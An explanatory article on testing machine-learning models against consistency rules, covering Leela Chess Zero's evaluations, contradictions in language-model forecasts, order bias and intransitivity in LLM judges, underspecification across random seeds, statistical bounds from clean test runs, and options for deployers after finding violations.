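Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays at a superhuman level. A neural network estimates how good a position is, and a search improves the estimate by examining positions that could follow. The resulting evaluation is the probability that the player to move wins minus the probability that this player loses. With a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, the position is worth 0.3. Fluri and colleagues let the search examine 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play, and checked four rules:

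- Board transformations: turning or mirroring the board changes nothing, as long as there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and neither king can castle. There are seven such changes, the same ones that give the copies of a square photograph of a mole.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black swap their set-ups, the evaluation stays the same. This works for any position.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, making it changes nothing. Leela evaluates each position for the player to move, so the value after the move must be the negative of the value before.
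- Recommended moves: the same holds after the move that Leela considers best, because the evaluation already assumes the best play on both sides.

The last rule is slightly inexact because each move removes a little uncertainty about the result. Fluri and colleagues don't count discrepancies that small as failures.

They tested the first rule on 200,000 randomly generated eight-piece positions, and the others on 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

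| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For board transformations, the researchers took the largest difference among seven copies of each position, which gave each position more chances to fail. Positions without pawns are also rare in master games.

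Large contradictions are also rare, occurring in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180, but a single one can decide a game. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate.

### More search, and a search for failures

Examining more positions makes Leela stronger and more consistent. These are the failure rates for recommended moves:

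| Positions examined per evaluation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |

The network alone often breaks the rule. Search hides most of these failures, but their number falls slowly as the search grows. Going from 400 to 3,200 positions takes eight times as much computation and cuts the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so roughly 53% to 69% of them remain after each doubling.

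Random positions are also an inefficient way to find the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, a form of falsification that needs only the program's outputs and no slopes:

1. Start with 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Score each one by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board makes a half turn.
3. Select the positions with high scores and pair them at random.
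4. Exchange pieces within each pair, for example the two knights on one board for the two bishops on the other.
5. Change each new position slightly, for example by moving one piece to a neighbouring square.
6. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new positions, until the program has analysed 50,000.

They ran it three times on a stronger version of Leela, which examined 1,600 positions per evaluation, and compared it with 50,000 random positions.

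| Method | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, three runs | 8.5% to 8.9% | 3.7% to 3.8% | 0.9% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The random method found about 5 positions with differences above 0.75, and the genetic search found 40 to 100. But the genetic search found fewer small differences. This may be an artefact, because the genetic search looked only at half turns. If the random method again took the largest difference among seven copies of each position, it had more chances to record a small one.

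Stockfish, another superhuman program, can evaluate positions with either a neural network or a formula written by chess experts. When Fluri and colleagues matched both versions to Leela's playing strength, the formula version had fewer large contradictions on all four rules, but it needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength. With the same amount of search as the neural version, it was roughly as inconsistent overall and much worse on board transformations. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

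### Forecasts that don't fit together

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. They wrote or collected 380 questions in 1,220 variants and scored the size of each violation on a scale from 0 to 1. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rule | Size of the violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | How far P(A) + P(not A) is from 1 | 0.6 and 0.65 add up to 1.25, so 0.25 |
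| Paraphrase | Largest difference between wordings of one question | 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.25 |
| Monotonicity | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years | ρ = 0.4, so 0.3 |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the difference between P(A given B)·P(B) and P(B given A)·P(A) | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so √0.09 = 0.3 |

To illustrate the monotonicity test, suppose a model forecasts how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and gives 9,000, 8,000, 8,200, 8,500 and 10,000. The total can't fall, so the forecasts should rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but they rank 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6 × 12/(5 × 24) = 0.4.

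Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if its size exceeded 0.2.

| | Negation | Paraphrase | Monotonicity | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

These figures date from 2023, and both models are long out of date. GPT-4 improved a great deal on the first three rules but much less on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. But the gap between the columns is partly due to how violations are scaled. Because of the square root, a difference of just over 0.04 between the two products counts as strong, whereas the sum of a negation pair must differ from 1 by more than 0.2. The monotonicity measure, by contrast, is lenient. If only two neighbouring forecasts are in the wrong order, the violation size is 0.05, even though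 the model has predicted that the number of people who have ever climbed Everest will fall.

Language models can give different answers when asked the same question more than once, so some of these contradictions could be due to chance. As a control, the researchers asked the question four times in identical words instead of in four different wordings. Chance accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

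They then tried to make the models more consistent with instructions in the prompt. In one version, they told the model to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. In another, they told it to restate the question in a standard form and answer that.

| GPT-4, strong violations | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
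| Answer the opposite question too | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| Restate the question first | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

The first prompt removed nearly all the negation failures but did not help with the other rules. The rise for Bayes' rule amounts to five of 51 question sets, which could be chance. The second prompt didn't even help with the rule it was meant for. So a developer who repairs a model until it passes the available checks can't assume it will pass others.

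### A worse record that wins bail

Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 people from the COMPAS data and asked whether each should get bail. They made ten altered versions of every record by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. A worse record should never turn a refusal into an approval, but it did in 78 cases (5%).

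Classifiers trained to score reoffending had the same kind of fault, but nobody trained this model for the task. Each person had several altered records, so the rate per comparison is lower than 5%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did better here than on forecasts because a record contains only a few items, so a simple and mostly consistent rule is enough.

In another legal test, the number of flipped predictions again depended on which inputs the researchers changed. A classifier read lists of facts from 500 cases and predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. When the researchers reworded a fact chosen at random, the prediction flipped only if the predicted probability was already close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the network gave the most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7% of the "violation"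 ones did.

### The price of a contradiction

Fluri and colleagues used a separate scale for each rule, so violations of different rules are hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure every violation by the largest profit a trader could guarantee if the forecaster's probabilities were prices in a betting market. If the forecasts are consistent, that profit is zero.

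In the kind of market they assume, a trader who moves a probability from F to p earns ln(p/F) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The trader moves both probabilities to 0.5:

| | Party A wins | Party B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on party A | ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 | ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.223 |
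| Bet on party B | ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.223 | ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 |
| Total | +0.041 | +0.041 |

The trader makes about four cents either way. For any pair of forecasts a for an event and b for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2·ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The forecasts 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. On the earlier scale, both pairs have a violation of 0.1, the distance of their sums from 1. The new measure is stricter near 0 and 1, which is sensible because an 11% chance is eleven times as large as a 1% chance.

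Paleka and colleagues applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight language models, and counted a test as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 58% of the negation tests, 56% of the paraphrase tests and 27% of the tests in which one event implies another. These rates don't show that o1-mini was worse than GPT-4, because the limit was stricter than the one Fluri and colleagues used. For forecasts near 50%, a negation test failed if the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to a sum that missed 1 by 0.1, half the error that Fluri and colleagues required.

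### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The questions in this study had already resolved, so Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

Violations of the rule P(A)·P(B given A) = P(A and B) were the most closely related to accuracy. Across the forecasters, their correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions. For all ten rules combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49.

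Part of this relation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test, which is unrelated to consistency, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The combined consistency measure was only slightly more informative than this error rate, but the conditional rule was clearly more informative. Consistency cannot replace accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase tests. However, consistency can be tested immediately, while a Brier score can be calculated only after the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency tests built from questions that resolve by 2028.

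They also tried using the trader's prices as corrected forecasts. If the model forecasts 60% for both parties, the corrected forecast is 50% for each. With GPT-4o-mini, this made the forecasts more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but it didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules. The correction doesn't guarantee consistency even on the targeted rule. Suppose three successive paraphrases of a question get forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70%. Correcting the first against the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second against the third gives about 65%, so the two corrected forecasts still disagree.

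### A repair that reads the reasoning

A newer attempt, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), had more success. It started with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, which searched the news before each forecast but still contradicted itself. On 1,587 test questions and the related questions generated from them, the mean squared gap for negation pairs was 0.047, so the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.2. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the typical difference was nearly 0.5. The model searches separately for each question, so related forecasts may rest on different articles.

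The repair works in three steps:

1. A language model writes related questions for each original one: its opposite, the alternatives to it, and a chain of events in which each implies the next.
2. GPT-5.1 answers each question separately and gives its reasoning.
3. A smaller model reads all the answers and the reasoning for the group and gives a new probability for each question. Yuan and colleagues trained it to be accurate and consistent and to stay near the original forecasts.

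| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The third method enforces the rules by arithmetic, which may not help. For example, if the forecasts for an event and its opposite are 0.8 and 0.6, the nearest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. If the event happens, this adjustment reduces the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.32 but raises the error on the original question from 0.04 to 0.16, because it moves the better forecast as far as the worse one. The reasoning can help identify which forecast to trust more. When Yuan and colleagues withheld it from the trained model, the gain in accuracy shrank from 9.3%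 to 2.7%.

The perfectly consistent forecasts were not the most accurate in this comparison, and the untrained model became less accurate as it became consistent. A user who cares only about accuracy could get about 70% of the gain by averaging ten runs, without enforcing any rule. The trained model is the better choice for someone who has to act on several related forecasts together, though it covers only three kinds of rule and requires the relationships between the questions as input.

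### Newer models on simple and hidden sums

When the prompt contains all the information, the newest models give a set of alternatives probabilities that sum to nearly 1. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each model, the sum was typically within 0.02 of 1. That is far better than GPT-5.1 with news search, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from easier questions.

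Potash's main test is harder. It uses the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X given z),

where the sum runs over the possible states z of something the model has to infer. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt gives their track records. From these numbers, one newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

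| Model | Average gap between direct answer and sum, in log-odds | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | Not detected |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | Not clearly detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | Not clearly detected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. The two columns use different averages, so the second can exceed the first. For the two best models, the direct answer and the sum differed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

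The second column separates contradiction from chance more carefully than the earlier control did. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after removing the variation between wordings. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's is mostly noise that averaging would reduce, while Gemini's persists when the question is asked again. Each model's estimate uses only 83 comparisons, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain.

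When the prompt stated every probability, all seven models were nearly exact on the simpler items, which required little more than arithmetic. The failures grew when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the event depended on several linked claims. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models wrote the least before answering, and when the same question was worded differently, the wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps.

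The gap is a useful warning because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap below 0.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a large gap means that at least one of the two numbers is far off. When the gap was large, the sum was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually closer for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek.

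The measured error also depends on how the probability is read from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen3.8-27B had an average negation error of 0.293 when researchers took the probability from the first word of its answer, and 0.122 when the model stated a number. Jev, a model built to return probabilities directly, had an error of 0.064, but the sum of its probabilities for three alternatives was 0.14 too high. Errors grow again when several components are combined. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists forecasts by such multi-component agents in which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to as much as 1.34 or as little as 0.71.

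### Answer order

Developers now often use language models as judges that read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Swapping the order of the answers should not change the choice, but in older models it often did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answer shown first won on 21 of 29 questions.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured the effect on 439 pairs of answers and subtracted the changes that occur by chance. If a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts after a swap, and 4 of 100 when given the same prompt again, the excess is 6. The excess was 37 for one and 21 for the other of two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It was at most 6 for five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is the clearest improvement in any of these tests,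 because the old and new models were tested on the same prompts.

Not every language model used as a judge strongly prefers one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases in which a judge's choice between two summaries changed when their order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had 908 such cases and chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and no strong preference for either position. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that order still affects models that judge images and text together, some much more than others.

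The same model can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but mostly the second in *BayesJudge*. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found the same reversal within one study. In cases where GPT-5.4-mini's choice changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time when judging which school text was easier to read, but only 3% of the time when judging student essays. A developer therefore can't correct for order on one task by subtracting a constant measured on another.

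Order also biases typed decision models, a new kind of judge that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. These models matter because an ordinary language model costs about 37 times as much per judgment. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, including Jev, and found the bias in all eight, with an excess of up to 24. Two of the eight are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which order hardly affected in its ordinary form. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order, so instructions aren't enough to remove the bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes it by construction, for the same reason that averaging over eight copies makes a diagnosis independent of quarter turns.

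Other irrelevant changes still affect the newest language models. Lukassen and colleagues found no decline since 2024 in how strongly an emotional tone or an invented citation affects judges. When they rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rule that tone and citations shouldn't matter is less certain than the one about order, because the rewriting may have made the answer less clear as well as more emotional, and penalizing an implausible citation may be correct.

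### Preferences that go round in a circle

If a language model acting as a judge prefers text A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. This rule is called transitivity, and preferring C to A instead creates a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, compare eight summaries of each of 30 news documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples of summaries formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

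Gupta and Kumar stress that the low rate understates how many documents are affected. Up to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the model and the quality judged. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% means nearly one cycle for every two documents. A single cycle makes part of the order arbitrary, which matters to someone who needs a full ranking of the eight.

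Brocai and Becker had six small, newer models compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays, and found no complete cycles. Part of the difference comes from their method. They asked about every pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed, so a model's least stable choices could not contribute to a cycle. Most of the remaining violations were milder ones in which a model rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. These made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples.

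Such a breach may not be an error. If B is slightly better than A, and C slightly better than B, each difference can be too small to notice even though the difference between A and C is noticeable. Transitivity of ties, like the expectation about income and subsidised loans, is then a rule that doesn't hold in the real world.

Brocai and Becker go further and argue that order effects and intransitivity are poor reasons to reject a judge, because both occur mainly between texts of nearly equal quality. In the usual model for rankings, text i beats text j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in quality. At Δ = 0.1 the probability is 52%, so a flipped verdict is little evidence against the judge, whereas at Δ = 3 it is 95% and a flip is probably a mistake. In their data, a judge's consistency on clearly different texts correlated at 0.90 with how well its ranking matched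 the human one. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which could be chance with only 12 data points.

The argument is sound for rankings built from thousands of comparisons, where errors on close pairs largely cancel out, but not for single decisions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which looks at setting priorities by comparing cases in pairs, cites earlier work on social services in which the models' choices were inconsistent and unreliable. It also concludes from the literature that intransitive preferences are common and get worse with weaker judges. When two people with similar needs compete for one place, the decision depends on a single close comparison, and the order in which a clerk enters their files could determine who gets the place.

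## Why accurate models break simple rules, and what follows for their use

The order in which a clerk enters two files can affect a language model's choice because ordinary training doesn't require the model to ignore that order. Training rewards the model for matching the examples, which leave much of its behavior unspecified.

The small network from the first section shows how much. It reproduced five training points exactly and still fell between x = 2 and x = 3. Another network of the same size,

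g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 4),

reproduces the same five points and never falls. It rises to 2, stays flat until x = 4 and then rises again. Any weighted average of the two networks also passes through all five points. Infinitely many functions therefore have zero training error, and all of these averages except g itself fall somewhere.

They all have the same training error. Which one training produces depends on factors such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Many developers also penalise large weights, which would favour g here because f needs weights of 2 and g only needs weights of 1. But the penalty is only a preference for small weights, and its agreement with the rule in this case is a coincidence.

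D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They show that these models can behave very differently from one another when used in new conditions.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

In one test, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They then tested all 50 networks on held-out photographs and on digitally degraded copies.

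| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The 50 networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy is 24 times as large on coarsely pixelated ones. If that spread follows a bell curve, the best and worst networks differ by about 11 percentage points on the pixelated photographs. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have no reason to prefer one network to another.

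Underspecification explains the differences between the networks, but not their shared fall from 76% to 20%. Choosing a different seed would not have prevented most of that fall.

The second test used models that predict from a patient's electronic record whether acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, will develop within 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using three kinds of recurrent network with five random seeds each. Hospital records show when staff ordered tests as well as their results, and the timing depends as much on the hospital's routine as on the patient's kidneys. The researchers therefore shifted the recorded times and removed laboratory tests to see how far the predictions relied on that routine.

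The versions had similar held-out performance but reacted differently to these changes. When two networks differed only in their random seed, the flipped decisions mostly concerned different patients or moments. Two hospitals could therefore use the same training procedure and data and still put different patients at risk. However, the rule that a test's timing should not affect the prediction is less firm than the rule that turning a photograph should not, because a test ordered at three in the morning may be a real sign that a doctor is worried.

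D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in networks for retinal photographs, skin photographs and language.

### Later evidence, and what the explanation leaves out

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, linked underspecification to monotonicity. They used the records of 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each input should affect survival. The researchers used the majority answers and further discussion to choose nine inputs for which an increase should only lower the chance of survival, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA).

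They then trained boosted trees with and without these nine constraints. To see what a model had learned about tumour stage, they set every test patient to the same stage, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each stage. Without constraints, the average predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the cancer got worse. A plain neural network trained on the same data also broke the rule, though its curve was quite different.

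With about 68,000 training records, the boosted trees had an AUC of 0.77 both with and without the constraint. We would expect this from underspecification, because if some of the equally accurate models obey the rule, a constraint can select one of them without losing accuracy. The constrained version was better with 100 or 200 training records and about equal in all the larger samples, which went up to 8,000.

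The two versions' predictions grew closer as the training sets grew, but stopped converging before they agreed. The violations also occurred at common input values, where underspecification is a weaker explanation because there should be enough records to determine the shape of the curve. Vallon and colleagues mention noise and selection in the data as other possible causes. They excluded survivors whose follow-up ended before ten years but kept patients who died in that time, which could have distorted some of the curves.

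Seeds also affect how developers choose between models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied claims that one medical-imaging model is more accurate than another. They added the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty from a limited test set:

SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where SE is the standard error of the difference between models A and B, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. If both are 0.01, SE can't fall below 0.014 however many patients the test includes. A lead of one percentage point then has about a 24% chance of pointing the wrong way.

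That floor may be too high. The calculation is a simulation, and the value of 0.01 comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test patients, so a few changed results can shift the average. Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to be smaller on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

Some violations have causes other than underspecification. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* distinguishes it from badly chosen data and from training that solves the wrong problem. The pneumonia records did show fewer deaths among people with asthma, and a blurred forecast of an uncertain storm does have the smallest expected squared error. In both cases, a perfectly trained model would still break the rule.

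Retraining the model with several random seeds is a rough way to tell these causes apart. If the violation moves or disappears between versions, the training data probably didn't determine the model's behavior there, and the developer can select a better version or add a constraint. If every version has the violation, the cause is more likely to be the data, the objective or the architecture. The check is imperfect because all the versions share the same training method and may behave the same way where data is missing.

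### What clean tests are worth

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its inputs, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
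|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with a failure rate of 0.01% would pass 30,000 tests in a row about one time in twenty. If one of n tests fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier fails on 0.5% of photographs from an old type of camera, which took 1% of the test photographs, and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.005%, and it has a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. At a clinic that takes half its photographs with the old camera, it would fail on 0.25% of them all, or 2,500 in a million, although the test results seemed to rule out more than 100 in a million.

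The tests also have to be independent. Nearly all the hospital test patients were variants of five people, so even a perfect result would have been far weaker evidence than the same result from as many unrelated patients. If a developer retrains a model until it passes a set of tests, that set no longer gives a valid bound, and the final model has to be tested on new cases.

When a rule compares two inputs, the failure rate depends on how the tester makes the second input. If the tester always adds 2 to the small network's inputs, the resulting bound applies only to pairs that are 2 apart.

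An adversarial search that finds no violations doesn't bound how often they will occur in use, because an optimiser doesn't draw inputs the way users do. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that appeared robust against weak searches had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Only a proof covers every input in a set, and it applies only to the rule, set and exact weights that were verified.

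### After finding a violation

A deployer first needs to estimate how often the violation would change a decision. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year. It draws 2,000 past applications at random, tries higher incomes in each, and finds six in which a higher income turns an approval into a refusal. The rate is 0.3%, but with only six cases the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.11% and 0.65%, or 110 to 650 applications a year. The share of applications with any violation would overstate this rate, because it includes violations too small to change a decision.

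The cost of each case matters just as much. A non-monotonic row estimate may delay a query by a few seconds, while a missed patient may die. Sometimes the right response is to drop the rule, as happened with property 2 of the aircraft networks. Otherwise the deployer has several options:

| Response | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with counterexamples or a penalty | Nothing, until someone verifies the new network | Can introduce other violations |
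| Constrain by construction | The rule, for every input | Can cost accuracy if the architecture is too rigid |
| Correct the outputs afterwards | The rule, if the correction covers all related inputs | Takes extra computation and can spread an error |
| Check at run time, with a fallback | No output that fails the check reaches the user | Misses violations outside the check |
| Restrict the inputs | The rule within the permitted set, if someone has proved it there | Leaves the other cases without a prediction |

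Building a rule into the model gives the most benefit for the least later effort, provided that the rule is correct and the developer can still change the model. The finished model still needs testing, as the two faulty LightGBM models showed.

Correcting the outputs suits a deployer who can't retrain the model, but a single bad output can affect many others. If a credit model wrongly gives a score of 5 at an income of 1, an upper envelope gives everyone with a higher income at least 5, so the corrected scores obey the rule but are worse than before.

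A run-time check tests outputs against a rule while the model is in use. For a limit on one output, such as "rainfall is never negative", this takes almost no computation. For a rule about pairs of inputs, the program must run the model again on related inputs, and it can try only some of them. Suppose it compares each of the small network's outputs with the output at x − 1. At x = 3 the output is 1, lower than the output of 2 at x = 2, so the check raises an alarm. At x = 2.5 and x = 1.5 the outputs are both 1.5, so the check passes at x = 2.5, even though the lower input x = 2 gives a higher output.

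The fallback, which might be a simpler model, a physics-based calculation or a person, needs as much thought as the check. Switching between two models can break a rule that each of them obeys. Suppose one model scores an income of x as 0.8x and is used below 3, while another scores it as 0.7x and is used from 3 upwards. Both scores rise with income, but an applicant whose income rises from 2.9 to 3 sees their score fall from 2.32 to 2.1.

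Restricting the inputs works well when the deployer can state the limits in numbers. The small network is monotonic for x from 0 to 2, so a system that rejects all other inputs obeys the rule. The network also rises from 3 to 5, but allowing that range as well would break the rule, because f(3) is lower than f(2). The limits are harder to state for photographs, because nobody has a formula for whether a picture resembles the training data closely enough.

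### Rules that a useless model can pass

A model that always gives the same output satisfies every monotonicity and invariance rule, because f(x₁) = f(x₂) for every pair of inputs. Trivial models can satisfy other kinds of rule too. A database estimator that always returns 0 satisfies four of the five counting rules and breaks only Fidelity-A. A pendulum simulator that always returns the current state as the next one never creates energy.

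Partial versions of this fault are harder to notice. If a chess program halved all its evaluations, its contradictions would halve too. A difference of 0.08 would become 0.04 and drop out of a count of differences above 0.05, but the program would choose the same moves. Violation rates therefore mean little unless the developer also reports accuracy. Ideally, the developer would also test a rule that requires the output to change.

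Rules can also be wrong. Vallon and colleagues' constrained and unconstrained models were equally accurate, so accuracy could not show whether the clinicians' nine rules were true. When the data underspecify a model in this way, someone has to choose using outside knowledge, and the result is only as good as that knowledge. Rules that come from counting probabilities or database rows are true by definition, but a survey of five clinicians gives informed opinion, which a deployer should compare with other evidence before building it into a model as a constraint.

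### When nobody can write the full rule

Perception tasks, such as spotting pedestrians, have only partial rules, and developers don't know exactly what inputs the network will receive. Without a clear specification, it is hard to guarantee that there are no bugs or to find which component caused a failure. Imperial College London describes a research project on this "problem of the missing spec", led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya, with Guy Katz of the Reluplex team as co-investigator. The project's approach was to identify and formalise more properties that tools can verify.

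Engineers can instead write the rule for the whole system. For example, they can require a car with automatic braking to keep a minimum distance from any obstacle. They can then use the car's speed and braking strength to work out how early the camera network must detect an obstacle. This rule doesn't depend on a definition of a pedestrian, but testing or proving it requires a model of the road, the camera and other people's behaviour, and the result holds only as far as that model is accurate.

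### What the authorities ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most general legal requirement. *Article 15* requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The systems should also withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and be protected against attacks, including adversarial examples.

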